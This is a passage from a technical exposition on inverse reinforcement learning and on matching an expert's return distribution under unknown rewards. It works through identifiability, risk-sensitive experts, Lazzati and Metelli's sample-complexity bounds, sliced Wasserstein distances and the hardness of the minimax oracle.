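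The reward can't be identified from any number of experts if part of the state evolves independently of the experts' actions and the rest of the state. Weather and stock prices are common examples. An expert can't influence such a variable, so a reward that depends only on it never affects an average-maximiser's choices. In an investment model with 400 states, where productivity evolved this way, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification. The reward became identifiable once the learner knew it was a weighted sum of three features: sales, remaining capital and investment.

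This negative result is more serious for return distributions than for average returns. Bad luck, such as a falling stock market, might make a cautious investor change strategy, so the learner needs to know how much money the investor loses when it happens.

Observing an expert in a single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the reward is the same at every step. An expert acts differently as the end approaches, so its choices at different steps can take the place of several experts. Cao and colleagues prove this for environments where every state is reachable at a common step and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The result doesn't cover rewards that can differ between steps.

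### Cautious experts and mistaken ones

These theorems require an expert that cares about average return and randomises in a known way, and the four-state expert does neither. A learner that ignores the history sees the expert play each action in s₃ half the time. The formula above then gives a₁ and a₂ the same reward in s₃, although their true rewards are 0 and 1.

A richer model adds a utility function for the expert's attitude to risk. In their work on learning utilities, Lazzati and Metelli assume that the expert maximises the average of U(return), where U is strictly increasing. The learner might know the reward and look for U, know U and look for the reward, or look for both. Lazzati and Metelli study the first problem and regard the last as the most interesting and difficult.

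Even when the reward is known, an expert's behaviour in one environment is usually consistent with many utilities. For example, if U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, an expert that prefers a sure return of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2 shows only that U(1) is at least 1. If the chance of winning rises to 70%, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.4, so an expert with U(1) = 1.1 would take it and one with U(1) = 1.9 would not. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utilities consistent with the same behaviour can lead to different choices when either the transitions or the reward changes. They also show that, even in the same environment, a policy that is almost optimal for one of these utilities can lose at least one unit under another.

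Observing the expert in more environments helps here too. If there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, the expert's optimal policies across all possible transitions and rewards determine U uniquely. Nobody could collect that much data, but the theorem shows that the ambiguity comes from observing the expert in too few situations.

To test whether people behave this way, 15 lab members were asked what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on the money already collected. The group was small and the choices were hypothetical, but the result supports the case for including memory. The model is still too narrow for the four-state expert, because no increasing utility can explain why it turns down a sure unit of reward after passing through s₁.

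Armstrong and Mindermann consider what happens if the learner assumes nothing about how the expert makes decisions. They describe an expert by a reward R and a planner p, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p. This is impossible without further assumptions, because one possible planner outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is, so every reward fits what the learner sees.

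A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They argue that this fails as well, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The expert has no preferences and its planner always produces this policy.
- The expert greedily maximises a reward that pays 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.
- The expert greedily minimises the negative of that reward.

Each of these takes little more description than the policy itself, while a realistic account of human goals and biases would be longer. For any sensible pair of planner and reward, there is also an almost equally simple pair with both reversed. A person who is good at getting what they want behaves exactly like a person with the opposite goals who is equally good at acting against them.

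The simplicity part of the argument is only semi-formal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that the claim is false for some contrived languages. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

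Robust matching doesn't require such assumptions, because it copies the expert's goals and mistakes together.

### The right averages and the wrong risks

Suppose the learner's assumptions about the expert are correct, and it finds a reward under which every policy has the same average return as under the true reward. This is enough to match the expert's average return but not its return distribution, as a change to the four-state example shows. The example is an original calculation, not a published result.

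Under the true reward r, step 2 pays 1 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. Let r′ pay a sure 0.5 at step 1 instead, and nothing at step 2. The last step is unchanged. Chance leads to s₁ half the time whatever the policy does, so for every policy

J(π, r) = 0 + 0.5 + P(a₂ at step 3) and J(π, r′) = 0.5 + 0 + P(a₂ at step 3).

The averages agree for every policy. Now compare the expert with a Markovian learner that tosses a fair coin in s₃:

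| Policy | Chance leads to | Last action | Probability | Return under r | Return under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | s₁ | a₁ | ½ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expert | s₂ | a₂ | ½ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss | s₁ | a₁ | ¼ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | s₁ | a₂ | ¼ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss | s₂ | a₁ | ¼ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | s₂ | a₂ | ¼ | 1 | 1.5 |

Under r′, both policies have a return of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. The Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is 0, so the learner appears to have copied the expert perfectly. Under r, the coin-toss policy is still at a distance of 0.5 from the expert, as is every Markovian policy.

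More demonstrations from an average-maximising expert would not help the learner choose between r and r′, because such an expert has no reason to act differently under them. This remains true if the expert also values randomness in its choices.

Shaping followed by redistribution turns r into r′. If s₁ has a potential of 1 at step 2 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping moves the reward of 1 from s₁ to the transition into s₁. The first step then gives a reward of 1 if it leads to s₁ and 0 if it leads to s₂, and every trajectory keeps its original return. Redistribution replaces this reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed 0.5, which does change the returns.

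Cao and colleagues remark that a reward that depends on the next state "adds no generality" in a fixed environment, since one can replace it with its average over next states. This is true if the expert cares only about average return, but averaging can remove the randomness in the reward that a risk-sensitive expert responds to.

The harmless changes are those that affect every trajectory's return in the same way:

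- Adding c to every reward adds Hc to every return. Both return distributions move by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same.
- Shaping is harmless if the payment depends on the state actually reached and the potential is the same for every state after the last step. The potentials then cancel along each trajectory.
- Multiplying every reward by k > 0 multiplies every Wasserstein distance by k. A perfect match stays perfect, but if the inferred rewards are a tenth of the true ones, the true error is ten times as large as it appears.

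When transitions are deterministic, preserving every policy's average return also preserves the return of every trajectory, because some policy produces that trajectory with certainty. Trajectory returns can therefore change while the averages stay the same only if transitions are random. This problem also disappears if several environments identify a deterministic reward table up to a constant. In the model of Skalse and colleagues, noisy comparisons between trajectories rule out all but harmless changes to the rewards that a run can reach.

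Even an exact table of average rewards may not be enough if the rewards are random. An action that always gives a reward of 1 has the same entry in the table as an action that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Wu and colleagues therefore try to infer a probability distribution for each reward. One of their motivations comes from neuroscience, where dopamine, a signal related to reward, varies considerably from trial to trial.

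Their method uses first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if its cumulative function is never higher, which means that it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. The method looks for rewards under which the expert's returns come as close as possible to dominating the learner's. It measures the violation by

∫ max(0, Fᴱ(x) − F(x)) dx,

where Fᴱ and F are the cumulative functions of the expert's and the learner's returns. This is the part of the Wasserstein area where the expert's function lies above the learner's.

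Wu and colleagues report good results on synthetic problems, animal behaviour and simulated robots, but the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning remains. A constant reward has no violation, so the choice between rewards also depends on a prior, a distribution expressing the learner's beliefs before seeing any data. The learner's attitude to risk is also an assumption. In the main experiments, the learner maximises CVaR, usually at level 0.05.

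The four-state example suggests a further difficulty with cautious experts. When the learner's policy is the coin toss, the violation is ¼ under the true reward and 0 under r′, so the criterion, leaving the prior aside, favours the wrong reward, r′. An expert that chooses less variation at the same average return does not dominate the alternative, which sometimes returns more.

### Why infer a reward anyway

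A reward can still be useful in situations where the expert's policy is not. Cao and colleagues cite the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that people adapt their decisions when economic policy changes, so a model of their past decisions may fail under the new policy. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, one needs to know what investors want from trading as well as how they trade now.

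Suppose that in the four-state example a₁ now leads from s₀ to s₁ with probability 0.9, and a₂ does so with probability 0.1. A learner given r can play a₁ first and a₂ in s₃, which earns 1.9 on average and never less than 1. The expert's old policy still earns 1 every time. A learner that has inferred r′ assigns the same value to both actions in s₀. If it picks one at random, it earns 1.5 on average. The error in r′ thus lowers its average by 0.4, though it had no effect on averages in the old environment.

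A reward doesn't always have to be fully identified to transfer to a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that any reward that fits the behaviour of two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. They tested this in a grid with wind, whose direction the agent can't influence. The reward was never fully identifiable, but four experts under different wind patterns were enough to find optimal policies for other patterns. Optimal here means having the highest average regularised return, so the guarantee doesn't cover risk.

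Skalse and colleagues are much less optimistic, because they allow the reward to depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Redistribution can change these rewards to x and 1 − x, for any x, without changing the average of 0.5. If the chance of winning rises to 0.6, the true average becomes 0.6, but the inferred average becomes 0.4 + 0.2x, which can be any number, such as 0 for x = −2 or 1 for x = 3. They prove that this can happen for every state and action whose transitions change. The error is smaller when rewards must lie between 0 and 1, since the inferred average in this example stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

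The other main reason to infer a reward is to do better than the expert. The earlier expert plays a 73% of the time, although a is worth one unit more than b. A learner that copies this policy also plays b 27% of the time, while one that infers the values can always play a and gain an extra 0.27 units per decision on average. This works only if the expert plays b by mistake or for variety. The four-state expert's choices in s₃ also look random to a learner that ignores the history, but they keep the expert's return at exactly 1.

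## Matching the return distribution under every possible reward

A learner that doesn't know the expert's reward can match its average return by keeping the gap small under every reward table at once. Lazzati and Metelli set the same goal for whole return distributions. Their robust problem is to

minimise over π the value of max over r of W(η(π, r), η(πᴱ, r)),

where r ranges over all reward tables with entries between 0 and 1, and π may depend on the whole history. Call this maximum the robust distance between π and the expert. The true reward is one of the tables, so the Wasserstein distance under the true reward is never larger than the robust distance.

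If the robust distance is small, the average returns also match closely, because two means never differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. The robust problem therefore needs at least as many demonstrations as matching average returns under every reward, and that number must grow with S.

The four-state example shows how much more the robust problem requires. Consider again the policy that tosses a fair coin in s₃ and otherwise copies the expert. Its average return equals the expert's under every reward. Let u be the difference between the rewards in s₁ and s₂ at step 2, and v the difference between the rewards for a₁ and a₂ in s₃. Both policies put probability ¼ or more on each of the expert's two trajectories, so that much already matches. The rest of the expert's probability lies on two returns that are |u + v| apart, and the rest of the learner's lies on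 two returns with the same midpoint that are |u − v| apart. This gives

W = ¼ · | |u + v| − |u − v| | = ½ min(|u|, |v|).

The true reward makes both differences as large as possible, which maximizes the distance, so the robust distance is ½. No Markovian policy does better, because each is ½ away from the expert under the true reward alone. The expert's policy has a robust distance of 0, but the learner has to remember whether it came through s₁ or s₂ to copy that policy.

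### A reward that identifies every trajectory

An exact solution to the robust problem has to reproduce everything about the expert's trajectories, and a single reward table is enough to prove this. Number the states from 0 to S − 1 and the actions from 0 to A − 1, and write i(s) and j(a) for these numbers. Lazzati and Metelli use the reward

rₕ(s, a) = 10^(−hSA − i(s)A − j(a)).

Every combination of step, state and action has its own decimal place. A trajectory's return therefore has H digits equal to 1, whose positions identify the states and actions that occurred. In the four-state example, with the states and actions numbered in order, the expert's two trajectories have the returns

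10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹⁸ + 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻³¹.

No two trajectories have the same return under this reward. A policy with exactly the expert's return distribution must therefore produce every trajectory with the same probability as the expert, so it also matches the expert's return distribution under every other reward.

### Why exact copying is expensive

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the number of demonstrations needed to learn the distribution over trajectories can grow exponentially with the horizon. They adapt their hard case from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The environment starts in one state, then moves at each step to one of S − 1 states, chosen uniformly at random regardless of the action. This gives (S − 1)^(H−1) equally likely sequences of states. The expert plays a₁ until the last step, where its action depends on the entire sequence. A table lists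 this final action for each sequence, chosen by a separate fair coin toss. The learner knows the transition model and the reward but not the table.

Suppose the learner receives N = (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations, one fewer than the number of sequences. Any given sequence has probability 1/(N + 1) in each demonstration, so it is missing from all of them with probability

(1 − 1/(N + 1))^N ≥ 1/e.

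The demonstrations contain no information about the last action after a missing sequence. Averaged over the coin tosses, the learner therefore puts half of that sequence's probability on the wrong action, whatever probabilities it chooses there. This makes the expected total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. Since this is an average over all the tables, every learning method has at least one expert for which the expected distance is at least this large.

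The power-of-ten reward gives each trajectory a different return, so the total variation distance between the return distributions equals the distance between the trajectory distributions. The result above therefore applies to returns as well. With 10 states and 10 steps, the expected distance is still at least 0.18 after 387,420,488 demonstrations. With only two states, the formula gives N = 0, so the result is informative only for three or more states.

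A larger number of demonstrations helps slowly. The remaining state, which the runs above never visit, lets Lazzati and Metelli make each of the hard sequences rarer as N grows. The lower bound then becomes

(S − 1)^(H−1) / (2e(N + 1)).

In the example with 10 states and 10 steps, reducing the total variation distance to 0.01 takes at least about 7.1 billion demonstrations in the worst case.

### Why approximate copying is cheaper

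These results depend on total variation distance, which counts two returns as different no matter how close they are. Under the power-of-ten reward, the returns are extremely close. The coin-toss policy in the four-state example illustrates the difference:

| Reward | Total variation distance from the expert | Wasserstein distance from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power-of-ten reward | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ |

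Multiplying the power-of-ten reward by 10⁸, so that its largest entry is 1, raises the second Wasserstein distance only to 4.5 × 10⁻²³. Most entries in this table are tiny, and mistakes about tiny rewards hardly change the return.

The same is true in the hard environment, where the learner only has difficulty choosing the last action. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, no reward at the last step exceeds 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A learner that plays a₁ until then and guesses the last action is therefore within 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the expert in Wasserstein distance, without seeing any demonstrations.

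The robust problem also includes rewards that make the last action important, but a reward table in this example has only 500 entries, far too few to single out a typical random pattern across 387 million sequences. An original calculation, using the union bound described below, shows that for nearly all of these experts, a learner that tosses a coin at the last step has a robust distance of at most about 0.03 when returns range from 0 to 10. The same learner's total variation distance under the power-of-ten reward is 0.5.

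A few of the experts follow patterns that show up in the return distribution under some reward. Suppose the expert plays a₂ at the last step exactly when it has visited s₁ an odd number of times before then. Let the reward be 1 for each of those visits and 1 for a₂ at the last step, and 0 otherwise. The expert's return is then always even, while the coin-tossing learner's is odd half the time, so the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is 0.5. A learner can discover a pattern like this without seeing every sequence, because it only has to estimate how often the return takes each value.

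### Returns as projections

A more geometric description of the problem shows why the number of entries in the reward table matters more than the number of trajectories. Represent each trajectory ω by a vector z(ω) with SAH entries, one for each combination of step, state and action. An entry is 1 if that combination occurred and 0 if it did not, so every vector contains exactly H ones. The return is the inner product of this vector with the reward table:

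return of ω = r · z(ω) = Σ rₕ(s, a) · zₕ(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

In the four-state example, the vectors have 4 · 2 · 3 = 24 entries. The expert's two trajectories share only the entry for s₀ and a₁ at step 1.

A policy induces a probability distribution over such vectors. The mean of this distribution is the policy's occupancy measure, so matching the expert's average return under every reward means matching the expert's mean vector. Each reward table defines a direction in this space, and projecting the distribution onto that direction gives the return distribution. The robust problem is to find a policy whose projected distribution is close to the expert's in every direction that a reward table can define.

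Two clouds can have very similar projections even if they share no points, so a learner may have a small robust distance even when it gets the probabilities of individual trajectories badly wrong.

### From one reward to all of them

Theorem 5.1 in Lazzati and Metelli gives a number of demonstrations that is enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every reward at once. For any reward r, the learner rounds r's entries to a grid, calculates the return of each demonstration under the rounded reward, and records how often each return occurs. It can calculate the estimate for any reward from the same N demonstrations, so it doesn't need to prepare them all in advance.

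The proof first bounds the rounding error. If the grid consists of the multiples of θ between 0 and 1, rounding each reward to the nearest multiple changes it by at most θ/2. The return of every trajectory then changes by at most Hθ/2, so the return distribution moves by at most the same amount in Wasserstein distance.

The bound of θ/2 can fail when 1/θ is not a whole number. With θ = 0.35, for example, the largest grid value is 0.7, so a reward of 1 changes by 0.3, which is more than θ/2 = 0.175. The error in each reward is still always less than θ. This matters because Lazzati and Metelli set θ = ε/(2H) in the theorem but θ = ε/H in its proof. With the theorem's value, the total rounding error is at most Hθ = ε/2, whether or not 1/θ is a whole number. With the proof's value, the same guarantee holds when 1/θ is a whole number but can fail otherwise. If θ = 0.35, the total error can reach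 0.3H, which is more than ε/2 = 0.175H.

For one fixed reward, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error. With probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−2Nε′²), the observed and true cumulative distribution functions differ by at most ε′ everywhere, so the area between them is at most Hε′.

The learner needs this to hold for every rounded reward. Each of the SAH entries can take at most 1/θ + 1 values, so there are at most (1/θ + 1)^(SAH) rounded rewards. The union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, gives

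P(failure for some rounded reward) ≤ 2 (1/θ + 1)^(SAH) · exp(−2Nε′²).

The demonstrations are the same for every reward, so the failures are not independent, but the union bound doesn't require independence. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = (1/(2ε′²)) · [SAH ln(1/θ + 1) + ln(2/δ)].

With ε′ = θ = ε/(2H), the rounding and sampling errors are each at most ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within ε of the expert's return distribution if the number of demonstrations is at least

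N = (2H²/ε²) · [SAH ln(2H/ε + 1) + ln(2/δ)].

This is of order SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithms. Lazzati and Metelli's final formula is slightly looser because it also multiplies ln(2/δ) by SAH. The exact union bound only adds that term, so higher confidence requires few extra demonstrations.

With S = 10, A = 5, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the grid has 21 values, which gives about 10⁶⁶¹ rounded rewards. The formula then requires about 305,000 demonstrations, a little over 400 times the 738 that the same calculation gives for a single known reward.

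Longer tasks also have larger returns, which partly offsets the dependence on H³. If H doubles to 20 and ε doubles to 2, the error stays at a tenth of the largest possible return. The number of demonstrations only doubles, to about 610,000, because the reward table has twice as many entries. The worst-case number of demonstrations for total variation rises from about 387 million to 1.35 × 10¹⁸.

The learner still has to turn the estimates into a policy. If a minimax oracle finds the history-dependent policy that minimizes the worst-case mismatch with them over all possible rewards, that policy's robust distance from the expert is at most 2ε.

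### The cost is a logarithm

The guarantee can cover an exponential number of rewards because the probability of a large error falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. In the example above, 200 more demonstrations reduce the bound on each failure probability by a factor of e, so the guarantee can cover e times as many rewards. Doubling the number of rewards takes about 139 more demonstrations.

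The argument applies to any class of rewards. Suppose there are M tables such that every reward in the class is within θ/2 of one of them in every entry, with θ = ε/H. The learner can then estimate the expert's return distribution to within ε under every reward in the class with

N = (2H²/ε²) · [ln M + ln(2/δ)]

demonstrations. For all tables with entries between 0 and 1, ln M is about SAH ln(1/θ). A smaller class has a smaller M, and the size of the state space matters only through M.

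The same calculation explains why matching in total variation requires so many demonstrations. Total variation distance is the largest error in the probability of any event, and if K trajectories are possible, there are 2^K events. The logarithm of this number is K ln 2, which is still exponential in the horizon. A Wasserstein guarantee needs accurate probabilities only for events of the form "the return under r is at most x", and there are far fewer of these once rewards and returns are on a grid.

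### The max-sliced Wasserstein distance

Statisticians have studied a very similar quantity. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects two distributions onto a line, measures the Wasserstein distance between the projections, and averages the result over all directions. The max-sliced distance takes the largest distance over all directions instead of the average, and *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) describes it as a stronger version.

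The robust distance is a max-sliced Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectory vectors, with the maximum taken over reward tables instead of directions of length 1. This link is an original observation; Lazzati and Metelli don't mention sliced distances.

Reward tables have no negative entries, but this makes little difference. Take any table with entries between −1 and 1, add 1 to every entry and halve the result. The new table lies between 0 and 1, and every return under it is half the old one plus H/2, so all Wasserstein distances are halved. Tables with entries between −1 and 1 include every direction of length 1, and none of them is longer than √(SAH). If M₁ is the usual max-sliced distance, then

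½ M₁ ≤ robust distance ≤ ½ √(SAH) · M₁.

Statisticians use sliced distances because the ordinary Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate in many dimensions. In D dimensions, the error of an estimate from N samples can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/D), so halving it can take 2^D times as many samples. The running example has 500 dimensions, so halving the error could take 2^500 times as many samples, which is infeasible.

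The max-sliced distance largely avoids this problem. *Max-sliced Wasserstein concentration and uniform ratio bounds of empirical measures on RKHS* (2024) shows that this distance avoids the curse of dimensionality under quite general conditions, even in Hilbert spaces, which can be infinite-dimensional. Boedihardjo (2024), in *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, proves essentially matching upper and lower bounds for the expected distance between a distribution on a Hilbert space and a sample from that distribution.

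This suggests that Theorem 5.1 may require more demonstrations than necessary, since its proof pays for every dimension separately at the finest grid. A standard refinement called chaining uses a series of grids, from coarse to fine, and pays for the fine ones only where small differences matter. All trajectory vectors have length √H, and for vectors of this length chaining gives a max-sliced error of order √(H/N), apart from logarithms. Multiplying by √(SAH) to allow for the length of reward tables gives

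robust error of order H √(SA/N), and hence N of order SAH²/ε².

This is also an original calculation, and it improves on Theorem 5.1 by a factor of about H:

| Method | Error with N demonstrations | Demonstrations for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over one grid | H √(SAH/N) | SAH³/ε² |
| Chaining | H √(SA/N) | SAH²/ε² |

Both rows leave out constants and logarithms.

A learner that uses only the observed frequencies can't do much better than the second row. Suppose that at every step after the first, all SA combinations of state and action are equally likely under the expert's policy. The observed occupancy measure then differs from the true one by about 0.4 √(SA/N) per step in total variation distance. Under the worst reward, these differences add up over the steps, so even the estimated averages are wrong by about 0.4 H √(SA/N). With 305,000 demonstrations in the running example,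 this is about 0.05, compared with the error of 1 that the union bound guarantees. A learner that also used the transition model might need fewer demonstrations, because it would not have to learn the transition probabilities from the data.

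## The oracle that replaces reward inference

With enough demonstrations, a learner can estimate the expert's return distribution under every reward, but it still has to find a policy that matches them. Inverse reinforcement learning would choose a reward and then plan for it. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this choice in Theorem 5.2 by assuming a minimax oracle, which takes the demonstrations and the transition model and returns the policy with the smallest worst-case mismatch.

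Write η̂ᵣ for the estimated return distribution under r, which the learner calculates from the demonstrations after rounding r to a grid. The mismatch of a policy π is

L(π) = max over r of W(η(π, r), η̂ᵣ),

where r ranges over all reward tables with entries between 0 and 1. The oracle returns a policy π̂ that minimises L over all history-dependent policies.

Like the minimax oracle for averages, this oracle performs computation but provides no information about the expert's reward. It also doesn't return a reward, so the learner never identifies the one the expert was following.

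### Ten demonstrations in the four-state example

An original calculation shows what the oracle does with a small sample. Suppose that chance led to s₁ in six of ten demonstrations and to s₂ in the other four. Leaving out the rounding of rewards, the probabilities of the trajectories are:

| Trajectory | In the demonstrations | Under the expert's policy | Under the oracle's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
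| Through s₁, then a₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through s₂, then a₂ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Through s₂, then a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

No policy can change the probability of reaching s₁. So if only s₁ gives a reward, every policy's return distribution is 0.1 away from the estimate, and every policy's mismatch is at least 0.1.

The expert's own policy has a mismatch of 0.2, because turning its distribution into the observed one requires moving a probability of 0.1 between two trajectories whose returns can differ by 2. The oracle's policy plays a₁ in a fifth of the runs that pass through s₂. Its misplaced probability of 0.1 is then on a trajectory that differs from the demonstrated one only at step 2, so the returns differ by at most 1 and the mismatch is 0.1.

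The oracle's policy thus makes a mistake that the expert never makes, to compensate for sampling error. Copying the expert's action after each history would reproduce the expert's policy exactly in this case, so the oracle isn't always the best way to use the data. But the oracle's policy has a robust distance of only 0.1 from the expert, so the damage is small.

### Why the error is at most 2ε

By Theorem 5.1, a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough for L(πᴱ) ≤ ε to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The expert's policy is among the history-dependent policies that the oracle considers, and the oracle returns the one with the smallest mismatch. Therefore

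L(π̂) ≤ L(πᴱ) ≤ ε.

Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so going from the expert to the learner through the estimate can't be shorter than going directly. For every reward r,

W(η(πᴱ, r), η(π̂, r)) ≤ W(η(πᴱ, r), η̂ᵣ) + W(η̂ᵣ, η(π̂, r)) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

This works as long as the expert's policy is one of the candidates, whether or not the learner can recognise it, so the oracle must search history-dependent policies as well as Markovian ones. With the ten demonstrations above, the two distances are at most 0.2 and 0.1, so the bound is 0.3, while the true robust distance is 0.1.

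The factor of 2 greatly increases the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a given total error. In the running example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, about 305,000 demonstrations give ε = 1 and hence a total error of at most 2. Guaranteeing a total error of at most 1 requires ε = 0.5, which takes about 1.49 million demonstrations.

### Imperfect oracles and smaller policy classes

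A real algorithm would probably find only an approximate solution. If its policy's mismatch exceeds the minimum by at most ε_apx, then L(π̂) ≤ ε + ε_apx, and the same proof gives a total error of at most 2ε + ε_apx. Lazzati and Metelli point out that an inexact solution adds ε_apx to the error in the same way when the learner knows the reward.

They also suggest searching a smaller class of policies to save time. Let β be the smallest robust distance from the expert that any policy in the class achieves. The policy that achieves it has a mismatch of at most β + ε, so the learner's total error is at most

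2ε + β + ε_apx.

For the Markovian policies in the four-state example, β = 0.5. With ε = 0.05 and ε_apx = 0.02, the bound is 0.12 if the oracle searches all history-dependent policies and 0.62 if it searches only Markovian ones. More demonstrations can lower either bound by at most 0.1.

Since β isn't multiplied by anything, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in the class even if the class doesn't contain the expert's policy. Li studies a similar agnostic setting in reinforcement learning, where the learner competes with the best policy in a given class without assuming that the class contains an optimal one.

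The oracle's factor of 1 may be hard to achieve efficiently. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines ordinary imitation, and models that generate sequences one element at a time, when no candidate matches the source of the data. In that setting, the standard training method's error can exceed the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows with H. According to the paper, there is "little hope" of an efficient algorithm that does much better in the worst case. This result doesn't cover return distributions, but it is a reason to suspect a similar difficulty there.

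The oracle also has to find the worst reward for each policy it considers. If its search always finds a reward whose distance is within κ of the true maximum, the chosen policy's mismatch is within κ of the best, and the total error grows by at most κ. If the search sometimes falls short of the maximum by an unknown amount, this bound is not guaranteed.

### Enough information, but no known algorithm

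Theorem 5.2 shows that the demonstrations and the transition model contain enough information to match the expert under every reward. It doesn't show that anyone can extract this information in a reasonable time. Information can be present but very slow to extract. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them.

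Learning theory often treats how much data a method needs separately from how long it takes to compute. As Li explains, in supervised learning the rule that picks the predictor with the fewest errors on the sample needs close to the smallest possible number of examples. Finding this predictor can still take far too long.

In principle, a computer could carry out the oracle's task to any desired accuracy. If the rewards are restricted to a grid, the task becomes a linear program with one unknown for each trajectory and a set of constraints for each reward. But the running example has about 10¹⁶ trajectories and 10⁶⁶¹ rewards on the grid, so this is impractical.

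Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether any efficient algorithm can find even an approximate solution to the oracle's problem, and they name the lack of a practical algorithm for unknown rewards as a limitation of their work. All their simulations use known rewards. They still describe their approach to unknown rewards as oracle-based in the version published at ICLR 2026. Wu and colleagues have a practical method for unknown rewards, but it infers the rewards and so doesn't solve the oracle's problem.

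### Too many trajectories and too many peaks

The following account of why the problem is difficult is original analysis, not a published result. It explains why the obvious methods fail but doesn't prove that every efficient method must fail.

The search over policies is a convex problem if each policy is described by the probabilities it gives to all possible trajectories. For a fixed reward, the return distribution is linear in these probabilities, so the area between two cumulative distribution functions is convex in them. The largest of these areas across rewards is also convex, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. The set of available policies is convex too, because tossing a coin to choose between two policies before each run produces another history-dependent policy. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum. The problem is still hard to solve because it has so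 many unknowns, about 10¹⁶ in the running example.

Markovian policies need only 500 numbers in that example, but describing the problem this way loses convexity. Take an environment with one state, two actions and two steps, in which a₁ pays 1 and a₂ pays 0. The expert tosses a coin and plays either a₁ twice or a₂ twice, so its return is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A Markovian learner that plays a₁ with probability x at each step is at distance

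|(1 − x)² − ½| + |½ − x²|

from the expert. This is about 0.41 at x = 0.293 and at x = 0.707, but 0.5 halfway between them. A convex function can't rise in the middle like this, so a learner that improves its policy in small steps may stop at a local minimum. Lazzati and Metelli suspect a similar difficulty even for a single known reward. They write that finding the best Markovian policy seems to require products of unknowns, which would rule out a linear program.

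The search for the worst reward has many peaks. Replacing a reward r with 1 − r changes every return g to H − g, which reflects both return distributions and leaves the distance between them unchanged apart from rounding. The average of r and 1 − r is the constant reward ½, under which every trajectory has the same return and the distance is zero. If the distance is positive at r, it is therefore equally large at 1 − r but zero halfway between them. This is impossible for a concave function, so the search lacks the concavity that would rule out false peaks.

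A search that changes one reward entry at a time can miss the mismatch. Suppose that half the demonstrations in the four-state example go through s₁ and half through s₂, and the oracle is checking the policy that tosses a coin in s₃. The policy's distance from the expert is ½ min(|u|, |v|), where u is the difference between the two possible rewards at step 2 and v is the difference at step 3. If the search starts from a constant reward, it always finds a distance of zero, because changing one entry leaves either u or v at zero. The coin-toss policy would then wrongly appear perfect, although the worst reward gives a distance of ½.

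Statisticians face a similar difficulty in computing the max-sliced Wasserstein distance, which requires searching for a direction instead of a reward table. *Markovian Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2023) warns that an iterative search may not reach the best direction even with unlimited steps, and the result may then not be a true distance.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2024) proves that a related problem, with curved projections and squared distances, is NP-hard to solve for two samples. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as fair principal component analysis, which is known to be NP-hard. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the oracle's problem, which uses straight projections, ordinary distances and data from a decision process,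 but it does make a fast exact method for finding the worst reward seem less likely.

### One running return for each reward

In the game for average returns, the learner only has to plan for the weighted average of the adversary's rewards. To try the same approach for return distributions, we can use another formula for Wasserstein distance. For distributions μ and ν, it is the largest value of

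(mean of f under μ) − (mean of f under ν)

over all functions f whose slope is between −1 and 1. The adversary can then propose pairs, each consisting of a reward rᵢ and a function fᵢ, with weights wᵢ. The learner looks for a policy that minimises the average of

Σ wᵢ fᵢ(return under rᵢ).

With one pair, the learner can work backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning, if it tracks the running return under that reward. With two pairs, it usually needs to track two running returns, because a sum of functions of different returns is not a function of one return.

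For example, suppose there are two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and the learner's penalty under each is the distance between its return and 1. With one step remaining, action b₁ yields 0 under both rewards, while b₂ yields 0 under r₁ and 1 under r₂.

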